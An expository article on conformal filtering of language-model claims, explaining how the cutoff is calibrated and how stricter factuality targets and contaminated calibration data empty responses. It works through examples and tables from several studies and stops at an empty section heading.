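# Factuality Targets and Empty Answers: What It Costs to Tighten Conformal Filters Against Contamination

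## How conformal filtering decides which claims to keep

Conformal filtering removes false statements from a language model's output. It splits a response into separate claims, scores each for how likely it is to be true, and deletes every claim whose score does not exceed a cutoff. Unlike many other systems that threshold confidence scores, it sets the cutoff using a sample of responses in which people, or a verifying model, have already labelled every claim true or false. This step uses a statistical method called conformal prediction, which guarantees, with a probability the user chooses in advance (say 90%), that the filtered response contains no false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced conformal filtering in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*.

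A response with no claims contains no false claims, so a filter can meet its factuality target by returning nothing. Real filters come close to this. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, filtered GPT-4o-mini's answers to Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries, at a 95% target. Of the filtered answers, 96.43% were free of unsupported claims, but only 9.70% had any claims left. The main open question about conformal filtering is how many true claims and whole answers disappear when a user tightens the target, or adds false claims to the calibration data to prepare for a deployment where more claims are false. The answer depends on how the filter's cutoff is set.

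### From a response to a filtered response

A language model receives a question, often with documents retrieved by a search step (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), and writes a response. A parser, usually another call to a language model, then splits the response into self-contained claims that a reader could check individually. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, a sentence about Abraham Lincoln is split into separate claims about his birthplace (wrongly given as Idaho), his office and what he was best known for.

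Next, a scorer gives each claim a number, with higher numbers meaning "more likely true". Mohri and Hashimoto asked GPT-4 for its confidence in each claim. They also sampled five alternative responses and counted how many contained the claim, which worked particularly well. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, compared prompted confidence scores with small entailment models, which classify whether a reference text supports a statement. Rehman and Yeh multiplied the similarity between question and passage by the similarity between passage and claim, and took the largest product over all retrieved passages. This score doesn't assess whether a claim is true, so a false claim on the right topic can score well.

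The filter then compares each score with the cutoff λ and keeps the claims above it. Finally, a merger, again usually a language model, joins the surviving claims into prose. The mathematical guarantee applies to the list of claims, and it extends to the prose only if the merger neither adds nor drops anything. Mohri and Hashimoto state this assumption explicitly and suggest showing users the claims next to the merged text so they can check it. The filter never corrects a claim or supplies a missing one, so anything useful in the output was already in the original response.

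### The calibration rule

To set the cutoff, the user needs a calibration set: n responses that have gone through the same generation, splitting and scoring, plus a true-or-false label for every claim. The rule reduces each of these responses to a single number, its top false score V:

V = the highest score of any false claim in the response, or −∞ if the response has no false claim.

V is the lowest cutoff that deletes every false claim in the response, and any higher cutoff also deletes them all. V does not depend on the scores of true claims, so the calibration step does not measure how many true claims a given cutoff will delete.

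The user then sorts the n values of V from smallest to largest and computes

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where 1 − α is the factuality target, α the allowed error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. The cutoff is the k-th smallest V. If k comes out as n + 1 there is no such value, and the cutoff is infinite. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, a follow-up on systems in which an agent decides what to search for, write the rule in this form. Mohri and Hashimoto's original version defines the same quantity as the lowest threshold from which every higher threshold is also safe.

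If at least k calibration responses contain no false claim, the k-th smallest V is −∞ and the filter keeps everything, which is sensible because the unfiltered model already meets the target. If α is smaller than 1/(n + 1), k exceeds n, so the cutoff is infinite and the filter deletes every claim of every response, however good the scorer is. Avoiding this requires at least 19 calibration responses for a 95% target and at least 99 for a 99% target.

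Papers differ on how to treat a claim that scores exactly at the cutoff, which can confuse anyone implementing the filter. Chen and colleagues keep only claims that score strictly above the cutoff. Mohri and Hashimoto, and Rehman and Yeh, also keep claims that score exactly at it, so in the calibration response that set the cutoff, the filter would keep the claim it was meant to remove. The difference matters only when scores tie, and both pairs add a tiny perturbation to the scores to break ties. The strict version is easier to reason about, because V itself is then a safe cutoff.

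### The guarantee and why it holds

The guarantee concerns one new response, drawn the same way as the calibration responses:

P(the filtered response contains no false claim) ≥ 1 − α.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, put it the other way round, as a chance of at most α that any false claim survives. Either way, the probability applies to whole responses, so a 90% target does not mean that 90% of the surviving claims are true. Suppose ten filtered responses each keep ten claims, one of them false. Then 90% of the claims are true, but no response meets the standard. In the GPT-4o-mini run above, which had a 95% target, 96.43% of responses were clean, while Rehman and Yeh found that 82.10% of the surviving claims were supported.

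*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the standard version of the short proof. Let Vₙ₊₁ be the new response's top false score, which nobody can observe because the new claims have no labels. By the definition of V, the filtered response is clean exactly when Vₙ₊₁ is no larger than the cutoff, which is the k-th smallest calibration value. The proof then only has to work out how often this happens.

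When all n + 1 values are sorted, Vₙ₊₁ is equally likely to be in any position if the new response is of the same kind as the others. It is at or below the k-th smallest calibration value exactly when its position is k or lower, which has probability k/(n + 1). Because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α. If no values tie, it exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the probability of a clean response. The formula for k includes the "+1" to count the new response. If k is n + 1, the cutoff is infinite, the response is empty, and the inequality holds trivially.

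This argument holds even if the scorer is bad. Mohri and Hashimoto include random scores among their baselines, and the guarantee applies to those just as it does to GPT-4's confidence scores. But a bad scorer gives some false claims very high scores, so the cutoff has to rise above them, which removes true claims too.

Conformal filtering counts empty responses as factual because of how conformal prediction works. Conformal prediction normally outputs a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with probability 1 − α. When the underlying model is poor, the set grows, in the worst case to include every possible answer. Mohri and Hashimoto noticed that any text implicitly defines such a set, namely all the statements that logically entail it. Deleting a claim makes the text less specific and the set larger. Every statement entails the empty text, so the set for an empty response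 includes every possible answer and always contains the right one.

The probability in the guarantee is an average over both the calibration sets one might have drawn and the prompts. Angelopoulos and Bates show that the true probability of success varies between calibration sets according to a Beta distribution. With a 90% target and 30 calibration examples, this distribution has a mean of about 90% and a standard deviation of about five percentage points. With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation falls to about one point. Mohri and Hashimoto, who had 50 hand-labelled responses per dataset and calibrated on half of them, saw factuality vary with a standard deviation of roughly nine points, though some of that must be noise from the equally small test half. Because the guarantee also averages over prompts, a filter can be right 90% of the time overall but much less often on obscure people.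 Cherian and colleagues found that filtered responses were correct substantially less often when their subjects were likely to be rare in the model's training data.

### What exchangeability demands

The step "equally likely to sit at any position" assumes exchangeability. A sequence of random variables is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a finite pool (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Here, exchangeability means that if someone shuffled the new response in with the calibration responses, no feature of the responses would help an observer guess which was new.

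Conformal filtering requires prompt-response pairs to be exchangeable. The claims within a response can depend on each other in any way, which is useful because one wrong premise often leads to several wrong claims.

The assumption also requires that deployment prompts come from the same population as the calibration prompts, and that the generator, parser and scorer stay the same. Chen and colleagues list query phrasing and changes of language model or parser among the things that can break it. False claims that appear in deployment but not in calibration also break it. The scorer must also be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the usual justification treats the scorer as fixed by separate data and requires calibration and deployment responses to be exchangeable given that data. A developer who tunes the scoring prompt to do well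 on the calibration set, and then calibrates on that set, makes the calibration responses look better than new ones will.

Labels matter as much as sampling, because the guarantee is about whatever is labelled false. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled claims by hand as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, and counted the first two as true. In Rehman and Yeh's experiments, a language model labels claims as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and only "supported" counts. A correct but irrelevant remark can therefore raise the cutoff in their system. If the model makes systematic mistakes, the guarantee applies to its labels, and to the truth only as far as those labels are correct.

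### Nine calibration responses, worked by hand

Suppose the calibration set has nine responses, with these top false scores in order:

0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.75, 0.92.

For an 80% target, k = ⌈10 × 0.80⌉ = 8, so the cutoff is the eighth value, 0.75. For 90%, k = 9 and the cutoff is 0.92. For 95%, k = ⌈9.5⌉ = 10, but there are only nine values, so the cutoff is infinite.

The first of two new responses has three claims, all true, with scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70. The second response's highest-scoring claim is at 0.85, and its other claims score below 0.70.

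| Target | k | Cutoff | First response keeps | Second response keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0.75 | 0.95 and 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.92 | 0.95 | nothing |
| 95% | 10 | infinite | nothing | nothing |

The first response loses one true claim at the 80% target, a second at 90% and its last at 95%. Whether the move from 80% to 90% improves the second response depends on whether its claim at 0.85 is true, which the filter cannot determine. If the claim is false, the 80% cutoff lets it through, which is one of the failures that target allows, and the 90% cutoff removes it. If the claim is true, the move to 90% deletes a correct answer because one calibration response, on an unrelated topic, contained a false claim with a score of 0.92. That calibration response affects this one because all responses share the same cutoff.

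The example also shows how coarse the rule is with little data. Any target above 80% and up to 90% gives k = 9, so a user who asks for 82% gets the 90% cutoff. The effect is milder in Rehman and Yeh's experiments, which use 30 calibration responses. Their 95% target gives k = 30, which selects the largest of the 30 values, so the single calibration response with the most convincing falsehood sets the cutoff. By the argument above, the filter's actual success probability is then 30/31, or 96.8%.

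### Measuring what survives

Because an empty response passes, the quantity in the guarantee alone is not enough to judge whether a filter is useful. Researchers also report several other measures, whose names vary between papers. Chen and colleagues coined "non-empty rate" for the most basic one. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) uses only two measures, "coverage", which corresponds to the guarantee, and "retention ratio".

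| Measure | Definition | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Response-level factuality | Share of filtered responses with no false claim, counting empty ones as factual | Empirical factuality, full support, coverage |
| Non-empty rate | Share of filtered responses that keep at least one claim | Non-empty response coverage |
| Factuality among non-empty responses | Of the responses that keep at least one claim, the share in which every kept claim is true | Non-vacuous empirical factuality, conditional full support |
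| Claim retention | Share of all claims kept, usually computed per response and then averaged | Retention ratio |
| Power | Share of true claims kept | – |

Retention is the share of all claims that the filter keeps, while power is the share of true claims that it keeps. A perfect filter would delete every false claim and no true one, so its power would be 100% and its retention would fall short of 100% by the share of claims that were false. Retention can therefore be low just because the model made many false claims, but low power always means that the filter deleted true ones. Chen and colleagues add "sufficient correctness", a measure closer to what a user cares about, which is whether the output still contains enough correct information to recover the answer to the question. Its conditional version is computed only on responses that had enough correct information before filtering, which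 separates losses caused by the filter from the generator's failures.

Suppose the second response's claim at 0.85 in the worked example is true. Response-level factuality over the two responses then stays at 100% at all three targets, while the non-empty rate falls from 100% to 50% to zero and power on the first response falls from two thirds to one third to zero.

A simple identity, which Rehman and Yeh use to read their results, ties the first three measures together:

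response-level factuality = (1 − non-empty rate) + non-empty rate × factuality among non-empty responses.

The first term is the share of responses that are empty, which count as factual because they contain no claims. If the guarantee holds, rearranging shows that the share of non-empty responses with a false claim can be as high as α divided by the non-empty rate. This bound is derived here, not taken from the papers. With a 95% target and a non-empty rate of 9.70%, about 52% of the answers users see (0.05/0.097) could contain a false claim without violating the guarantee. If the non-empty rate fell to 5%, every answer users see could contain one.

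The GPT-4o-mini run on Natural Questions did better than this worst case, but how much better depends on the averaging method. Rehman and Yeh report that 71.72% of the non-empty answers were fully supported, while putting their other two figures into the identity gives about 63%. The two results probably differ because Rehman and Yeh average over 100 random splits of the same 60 questions and weight each split equally, regardless of how many non-empty answers it has. At the run's non-empty rate, a test half of 30 questions has about three non-empty answers.

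## Why a stricter target empties responses, and how quickly

In all six multi-hop settings that Rehman and Yeh tested, more than half of the unfiltered responses contained no unsupported claims. At a 95% target, the filter still emptied between 49% and 90% of responses. In the worst setting, GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, at least 46% of all responses contained no unsupported claims but were emptied anyway, because false claims in other responses had set the cutoff.

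### The most convincing false claims set the cutoff

To find V, Mohri and Hashimoto go through a response's claims from the highest score down and stop at the first false one. A response with one high-scoring false claim therefore gets the same V as a response with that claim and ten lower-scoring false ones.

The target sets how many of these convincing falsehoods may pass the cutoff. With 1,000 calibration responses, an 80% target puts the cutoff at the 200th highest V, a 95% target at the 50th highest and a 99% target at the 10th highest. Each tightening moves the cutoff further into the range of the scorer's worst mistakes.

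The outcome for a new response depends on its V and on T, the highest score of any true claim in it. If V is above the cutoff, a false claim survives and the response fails. If V is at or below the cutoff and T is above it, the response keeps at least one true claim and no false ones. If both are at or below the cutoff, the response is empty. Even a response with no false claims ends up empty if T is at or below the cutoff.

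Failed responses are never empty, because a false claim has survived in them. This puts a floor under the non-empty rate. Suppose calibration is exact, meaning that a filtered response is clean with probability exactly 1 − α. Then a share α of responses fail, and

non-empty rate = α + share of responses that are clean and keep something.

The non-empty rate cannot fall below α, and if it gets there, every answer that a reader sees contains a false claim. (This follows from the definitions and does not appear in the papers.)

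### A perfect scorer and an uninformative one

If this account of the mechanism is right, the filter should remove no true claims with a perfect scorer and many with a useless one. Mohri and Hashimoto included both scorers in their comparisons, but the calculations below are not theirs.

Their "oracle" gives a true claim a score of 1 and a false claim a score of 0, which requires knowing the answers in advance. Every V is then lower than every true claim's score. As long as the target is at most n/(n + 1), the cutoff is one of the V values, so filtering removes no true claims and power stays at 100%. Only responses that had no true claims can come out empty. A higher target makes the cutoff infinite, which deletes every claim even with oracle scores.

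The scorer has to rank claims correctly across responses, not just within each one. For example, a response about a famous person might have a true claim scored at 0.95 and a false one at 0.80, while a response about an obscure person has a true claim at 0.60 and a false one at 0.40. The true claim scores higher in each response, but a cutoff of 0.80 still deletes the true claim about the obscure person. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried replacing each score with the claim's rank within its response, divided by the number of claims. This spread the losses more evenly across responses but removed more claims overall.

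At the other extreme, suppose the claims' scores are random, independent of each other and of whether the claims are true. Only the order of the scores matters, so we can take them to be uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose also that every response has four true claims and one false one, and that the calibration set is large. V is then uniform too, so the cutoff is 1 − α. A true claim survives with probability α, and a response is empty with probability (1 − α)⁵.

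| Target | True claims kept (power) | Non-empty rate | Factuality among non-empty responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 67.2% | 70.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 41.0% | 75.6% |
| 95% | 5% | 22.6% | 77.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 4.9% | 79.6% |

The guarantee holds in every row, but the filter meets it almost entirely by returning less. At strict targets, a non-empty response usually has one surviving claim, picked at random from five. Factuality among non-empty responses therefore approaches 80%, the share of claims that were true before filtering, and no target can raise it above that. As α falls, the non-empty rate falls almost in proportion.

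That proportionality is useful to look for in real data. If halving the allowed error also halves the number of answers, the scorer is no longer separating true claims from false ones at the top of its range.

### How reliable the remaining answers are

Since every failed response is non-empty, the share of all responses that fail is the non-empty rate multiplied by the failure rate among non-empty responses. With exact calibration this product equals α, which turns the earlier worst-case bound into an equation:

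factuality among non-empty responses = 1 − α / (non-empty rate).

At a 95% target, 90% of a filter's answers are clean if it answers half of all questions, but 50% are clean if it answers one in ten.

The equation also implies that a stricter target raises factuality among non-empty responses only if the non-empty rate falls by a smaller proportion than α does. Raising the target from 90% to 95% halves α, so if the non-empty rate also halves, readers get half as many answers that are no more reliable than before. If the non-empty rate falls by more than half, the remaining answers are less reliable.

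### Early results with GPT-4

The first measurements gave little sign that stricter targets empty responses. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto filtered GPT-4's responses to prompts from three datasets. On FActScore, a set of requests for short biographies, only 25–30% of the unfiltered responses were free of false claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, filtering raised the share by about 15 percentage points, from the high seventies, and removed about a quarter of the claims. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it raised the share by a similar amount and removed only about a tenth of the claims.

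Mohri and Hashimoto also checked whether the filter was simply removing every claim from responses to hard prompts. At the 80% target on FActScore, most responses lost about half of their claims, and they concluded that the filter was far from merely abstaining. Some responses did lose all their claims, though. GPT-4's biography of the Colombian athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera originally gave a birth date, a gold medal and a personal best. After filtering, it became a statement of uncertainty and a suggestion to use a search engine. The prompt for the merging step instructed GPT-4 to say that it didn't know enough if no claims were left.

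These results are compatible with the much worse ones from 2026. A biography makes many claims, and a response counts as non-empty if even one passes the cutoff, so long responses are rarely empty. The targets were also looser. At 80%, Rehman and Yeh's multi-hop filters kept between 45% and 83% of claims, a range that includes the FActScore result. The heaviest losses came at 95%. Mohri and Hashimoto had warned in their theoretical section that the cutoff could leave responses "uninformative or even empty".

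### Multi-hop and agentic retrieval in 2026

Rehman and Yeh's September 2026 study examines multi-hop retrieval, in which a system searches, rewrites its query based on what it found, and searches again. Their system made up to three searches and collected up to ten passages each time. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and GPT-4o-mini on 60 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need evidence from more than one document. Each model also rewrote the queries, split its own responses into claims and labelled those claims as supported or not.

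Each model answered each question once, and only the cutoff changed between targets. The 100 random splits into 30 calibration and 30 test responses show how much the results depend on which responses are used for calibration, but they add no new questions or answers. Each table cell gives the non-empty rate, then factuality among non-empty responses, both in percent.

| Multi-hop setting | 80% target | 85% | 90% | 92.5% | 95% |
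|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HotpotQA | 88.60 / 78.65 | 76.67 / 84.95 | 60.57 / 87.06 | 42.93 / 86.83 | 22.00 / 90.83 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 92.80 / 79.75 | 75.57 / 83.62 | 66.53 / 84.48 | 55.80 / 88.53 | 31.90 / 92.63 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 80.67 / 78.15 | 70.00 / 83.20 | 63.03 / 85.44 | 57.57 / 88.61 | 51.40 / 93.78 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 79.80 / 76.91 | 65.73 / 81.61 | 51.80 / 83.82 | 32.47 / 85.07 | 10.80 / 78.48 |
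| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 64.60 / 70.28 | 46.43 / 74.34 | 31.97 / 73.89 | 20.60 / 73.48 | 9.70 / 71.72 |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 92.57 / 80.71 | 84.93 / 86.37 | 78.03 / 89.51 | 69.97 / 92.43 | 48.43 / 95.05 |

Rehman and Yeh also ran Llama on HotpotQA with a single search. Its non-empty rate fell from 81.43% at the 80% target to 20.97% at the 95% target. This is close to the multi-hop result, so the extra searches are probably not why strict targets empty so many responses.

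The worst result is for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions. As the target tightens, its non-empty rate drops from 64.60% to 9.70%, while factuality among the remaining answers barely changes, from 70.28% to 71.72%. Across the intermediate targets, the number of non-empty answers falls roughly in proportion to the allowed error, as it would with random scores. The share of surviving claims that are supported declines from 87.12% at the 80% target to 82.10% at 95%, which can happen because the score measures relevance rather than truth.

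In this setting, the last step, from a 90% to a 95% target, was not worthwhile because it removed about 16 clean answers per 100 questions and only about 6 bad ones. The 90% filter returned about 32 answers per 100 questions, 22 of them clean. The 95% filter returned about 10, 6 of them clean.

In October 2026, Rehman and Yeh repeated the exercise with agentic retrieval, in which the model decides after each search whether to continue, again with at most three searches. They kept Llama and replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-6 Luna, which Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, describes as a lower-tier model for common tasks. The only change to the score was that a passage found by a follow-up search now counted as relevant if it matched the follow-up query, even if it didn't match the user's original question. They used the same sample sizes and 100 random splits. The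 "No filter" column gives the share of unfiltered responses that were fully supported.

| Agentic setting | No filter | 80% target | 85% | 90% | 92.5% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, HotpotQA | 81.40 | 97.73 / 82.66 | 88.30 / 86.41 | 79.60 / 88.82 | 67.30 / 91.50 | 36.47 / 95.23 |
| Luna, Natural Questions | 65.33 | 79.27 / 78.06 | 63.03 / 82.23 | 51.37 / 84.53 | 35.77 / 86.15 | 17.23 / 89.14 |
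| Luna, TriviaQA | 85.33 | 98.47 / 85.66 | 84.60 / 87.59 | 74.43 / 89.40 | 64.80 / 91.99 | 51.20 / 95.56 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 70.87 | 90.73 / 78.26 | 83.17 / 84.82 | 77.63 / 87.88 | 72.17 / 91.13 | 38.73 / 93.26 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 64.83 | 82.47 / 77.54 | 62.67 / 80.44 | 51.23 / 82.16 | 40.73 / 86.30 | 21.00 / 91.47 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 66.80 | 86.33 / 78.04 | 77.03 / 83.69 | 73.47 / 86.86 | 70.43 / 90.51 | 60.17 / 94.56 |

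Luna does better on Natural Questions than GPT-4o-mini did, but the pattern is similar. The non-empty rate falls from 79.27% to 17.23%, and the filter keeps only 10.72% of claims at the 95% target. Factuality among non-empty responses improves from 65.33% without a filter to 89.14%. Rehman and Yeh did not design the two studies as a matched comparison, so the newer model or the agentic search may not explain Luna's better results. Each model also labels its own claims, so a more lenient labeller could be part of the reason Llama appears to beat GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions (31.90% non-empty against 9.70% at the 95% target).

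Many more TriviaQA responses remain non-empty at the 95% target. The dataset has the highest non-empty rate for every model in both studies, between 48% and 60%, and around 95% of the remaining answers are clean. In the multi-hop study, TriviaQA led at 95% for Llama even though its non-empty rate at the 80% target was lower than on either of the other datasets, because the rate fell much more slowly as the target rose.

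In the agentic runs without a filter, Llama's responses were fully supported about equally often on TriviaQA (66.80%) and Natural Questions (64.83%), yet the 95% filter kept nearly three times as many answers on TriviaQA. The share of responses with errors therefore can't explain the gap. On TriviaQA, most responses have at least one true claim that scores higher than the highest-scoring false claims, while on Natural Questions most do not. Rehman and Yeh do not explain the differences between datasets, and with 60 questions in each, a handful of claims could be responsible.

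The unfiltered rate matters more at loose targets. If at least 25 of the 30 calibration responses are clean, the 80% cutoff is −∞ and the filter deletes nothing. Luna's TriviaQA responses were clean on about 51 of the 60 questions, so this happens in roughly three quarters of random splits. Its 98.47% non-empty rate at that target therefore mostly reflects splits in which the filter deleted nothing. By the 95% target, Luna's non-empty rate on TriviaQA had fallen below Llama's, even though Luna started with far fewer faulty responses.

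Other scorers have the same problem. On FActScore, Chen and colleagues found that both their prompted confidence scores and their entailment models had quite limited power at high targets.

### Why so much disappears between 92.5% and 95%

In most of these settings, the non-empty rate falls most at the last step. For agentic Llama on HotpotQA, it falls about 5 percentage points between the 90% and 92.5% targets, then 33 points between 92.5% and 95%. Much of this comes from having only 30 calibration responses.

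With n = 30, Rehman and Yeh's five targets select the 25th, 27th, 28th, 29th and 30th smallest V. Dividing each rank by 31 gives the cutoff's actual average success probability, which is 80.6%, 87.1%, 90.3%, 93.5% and 96.8%, respectively. The last step lowers the allowed error by a third, from 7.5% to 5%, but it halves the actual average error, from 2/31 to 1/31.

Raising the target from 92.5% to 95% also removes the filter's only protection against outliers. At 92.5%, the cutoff is the second-highest V in the calibration half, so one unusually convincing false claim cannot set it. At 95%, the cutoff is the highest V. The response with the highest V among the 60 in a setting has a 50% chance of landing in the calibration half, so the same false claim sets the cutoff in about half of the 100 random splits.

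If that claim outscores nearly every true claim, the filter returns almost nothing in half of the splits, and the average non-empty rate falls by about half. The published figures fit this well. In seven of the two studies' eight settings that use HotpotQA or Natural Questions, the non-empty rate at the 95% target is between 47% and 57% of its value at 92.5%. In the eighth, GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA, it is a third. On TriviaQA it is between 69% and 89%. However, a scorer that can't separate true claims from false ones at the top of its range would also halve the non-empty rate when the allowed error halves. Telling a single outlier from a generally weak scorer would require results for the individual splits, not just the averages.

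Thirty is an unlucky number of calibration responses for a 95% target. The table shows what other sizes would give.

| Calibration responses | Cutoff for a 95% target | Average success probability |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | highest V | 95.0% |
| 30 | highest V | 96.8% |
| 38 | highest V | 97.4% |
| 39 | second-highest V | 95.0% |
| 60 | third-highest V | 95.1% |
| 1,000 | 50th-highest V | 95.0% |

Adding a 39th response to a set of 38 lets the filter ignore its worst outlier and lowers the average success probability from 97.4% to the 95% the user asked for. Someone deploying one of Rehman and Yeh's systems would not need to hold back questions for testing, so they could calibrate on all 60 and ignore the two most convincing falsehoods. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 calibration examples enough for most purposes, and at that size no single response has much influence.

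The extra strictness doesn't make a small calibration set safe either. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) considers 30 calibration examples and a 90% target. About 15% of calibration sets produce a cutoff whose true success probability is below 85%, and about 4% produce one below 80%. With a 95% target, the same formula gives a 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, chance that the true success probability is below 95%. So a user with 30 calibration responses loses many more answers than the target requires on average, and still has about a one-in-five chance of missing it.

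### Why the published rates look better than the identity implies

The table below compares the exact-calibration equation's predictions with the experimental results, using the error that each cutoff actually allows. The first figure in each cell is the predicted factuality among non-empty responses, calculated from the published non-empty rate. The second is the figure that Rehman and Yeh report.

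| Target | Allowed error | GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | Luna, Natural Questions | GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6/31 | 70.0 / 70.28 | 75.6 / 78.06 | 79.1 / 80.71 |
| 85% | 4/31 | 72.2 / 74.34 | 79.5 / 82.23 | 84.8 / 86.37 |
| 90% | 3/31 | 69.7 / 73.89 | 81.2 / 84.53 | 87.6 / 89.51 |
| 92.5% | 2/31 | 68.7 / 73.48 | 82.0 / 86.15 | 90.8 / 92.43 |
| 95% | 1/31 | 66.7 / 71.72 | 81.3 / 89.14 | 93.3 / 95.05 |

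The predictions are close to the reported figures at loose targets. They also match the steady improvement on TriviaQA and the lack of steady improvement for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions. But every reported figure is higher than its prediction, and on Natural Questions the gap widens as answers become scarce.

The reason is that Rehman and Yeh give each split's share of clean answers equal weight, however few answers the split has. Suppose one split has a single answer, which is clean, and another has nine answers, of which five are clean. The shares are 100% and 56%, which average to 78%, but only six of the ten answers, or 60%, are clean. The identity gives the share of clean answers across all splits combined, which is 60% in this example.

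The two methods disagree here because the share of clean answers in a split is closely linked to how many answers survive. When the most convincing false claim lands in the calibration half, the 95% cutoff sits above every false claim in the test half, so the few answers that survive are all clean. When it lands in the test half, the cutoff is lower, more answers survive, and at least one of them contains a false claim. Averaging the shares gives equal weight to every split with any surviving answers, however few there are.

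The effect is larger when fewer answers are left. For GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA at the 90% target, 78% of responses are non-empty, and the reported figure is 0.6 percentage points above the one implied by overall factuality. On Natural Questions, the difference is 4.5 points at the 90% target, where 32% of responses are non-empty, and 8.5 points at the 95% target, where 9.70% are non-empty.

This matters most for Luna on Natural Questions, where raising the target from 92.5% to 95% lost half of the answers. If the cutoffs were exactly calibrated, the chance that a given answer was clean stayed at about 81–82%, so the rise in the reported figure from 86.15% to 89.14% was not a gain in reliability.

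## What contamination does to the cutoff and the guarantee

Rehman and Yeh drew their calibration and test responses from the same questions, so their filters lost all those answers without any mismatch between the two sets. In practice, one set may be contaminated, meaning that some of its responses come from a different source, usually one that makes more false claims.

Language-model researchers more often use "contamination" to mean benchmark leakage, where test questions and their answers get into a model's training data and inflate its scores. Leakage is a separate problem, but it can also make a filter's cutoff too low, because a model that has memorised the calibration questions makes fewer false claims about them than about new questions.

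### Kinds of contamination

The simplest kind of contamination is extra false claims in some responses, perhaps because the search step returned a misleading document. Chen and colleagues simulate this by replacing true claims with distractors, which are false claims written to look plausible.

A change of generator affects every response. Chen and colleagues tested this with three small open-weight models, calibrating each model's filter on either 50 of that model's own responses or 50 of Mohri and Hashimoto's hand-labelled GPT-4 examples. With the GPT-4 examples, response-level factuality could fall below the target, especially at high targets. For Qwen3-4B, the drop was significant on MATH. Some entailment-based scorers still met the target for that model, but they kept far fewer true claims and were less robust with Llama-3.2-3B.

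Wrong labels can contaminate a calibration set even if every response in it comes from the right source. If the labeller marks a true claim as false, that claim's score can become the response's top false score V and push the cutoff up.

The effect of contamination also depends on whether it occurs in the calibration set, in deployment, or in both. A simple model covers all three cases.

### A mixture of two sources

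The statistician Peter Huber introduced the standard model of contamination in 1964. In this model, a share 1 − ε of the responses comes from a clean source, and the remaining share ε comes from an arbitrary one. Defining ε as the share of contaminated claims instead gives different results, because a longer response is more likely to contain at least one such claim.

Calibration uses only V, and a response fails only if its V is above the cutoff, so the guarantee depends on the contaminated responses only through g, the share of them with a V above the cutoff. This share ranges from 0, where no contaminated response contains a false claim that survives the filter, to 1, where every one does.

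The following calculations apply the mixture to V. They assume the calibration set is large enough that almost exactly a fraction α of its responses have a V above the cutoff.

Suppose that the calibration set is clean and only deployment is contaminated. Clean responses then fail at the rate α and contaminated ones at the rate g, so

failure rate in deployment = (1 − ε)α + εg.

In the worst case g is 1, and the failure rate is (1 − ε)α + ε. With a 90% target and 5% contamination, that is 14.5% instead of 10%. A stricter target reduces only the first term, so the worst-case failure rate is still 9.75% at a 95% target and 5.95% at a 99% target. It can't fall below 5% unless the filter deletes everything.

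Now suppose that the calibration set is contaminated and deployment is clean. The calibration rule leaves a share α of the mixed set above the cutoff, and contaminated responses take up εg of that share. The rest belongs to the clean responses, which make up 1 − ε of the set, so

failure rate of clean responses = (α − εg) / (1 − ε).

If the contaminated responses contain no high-scoring false claims, g is 0 and clean responses fail at the rate α/(1 − ε). This could happen if a developer padded the calibration set with easy questions. If every contaminated response has a V above the cutoff, clean responses fail at the rate (α − ε)/(1 − ε), which is below the rate the user asked for. With a 90% target and 5% contamination, these rates are 10.5% and 5.3%. Contamination therefore adds at most about half a percentage point to the failure rate when it makes the filter too lenient. It can cut the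 failure rate almost in half when it makes the filter too strict, but the filter then also removes more true claims.

The formula also shows that contamination has no effect when g equals α. Contaminated responses then exceed the cutoff as often as clean ones do, so the clean failure rate stays at α.

If calibration and deployment contain the same mixture of clean and contaminated responses, the responses are exchangeable and the ordinary guarantee holds, but only for the mixture as a whole. Suppose the target is 90% and 50 of 1,000 deployed responses are contaminated. The target would still be met if all 50 contaminated responses and 50 of the 950 clean ones contained a false claim. If those 50 contaminated responses were the only ones on a particular subject, everyone who asked about that subject would get a false claim.

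| Where the contamination is | Failure rate at allowed error α | With α = 10% and ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment only | (1 − ε)α to (1 − ε)α + ε | 9.5% to 14.5% |
| Calibration only | (α − ε)/(1 − ε) to α/(1 − ε), for clean responses | 5.3% to 10.5% |
| Both, same mixture | α overall | 10% |

### The worst-case tightened level

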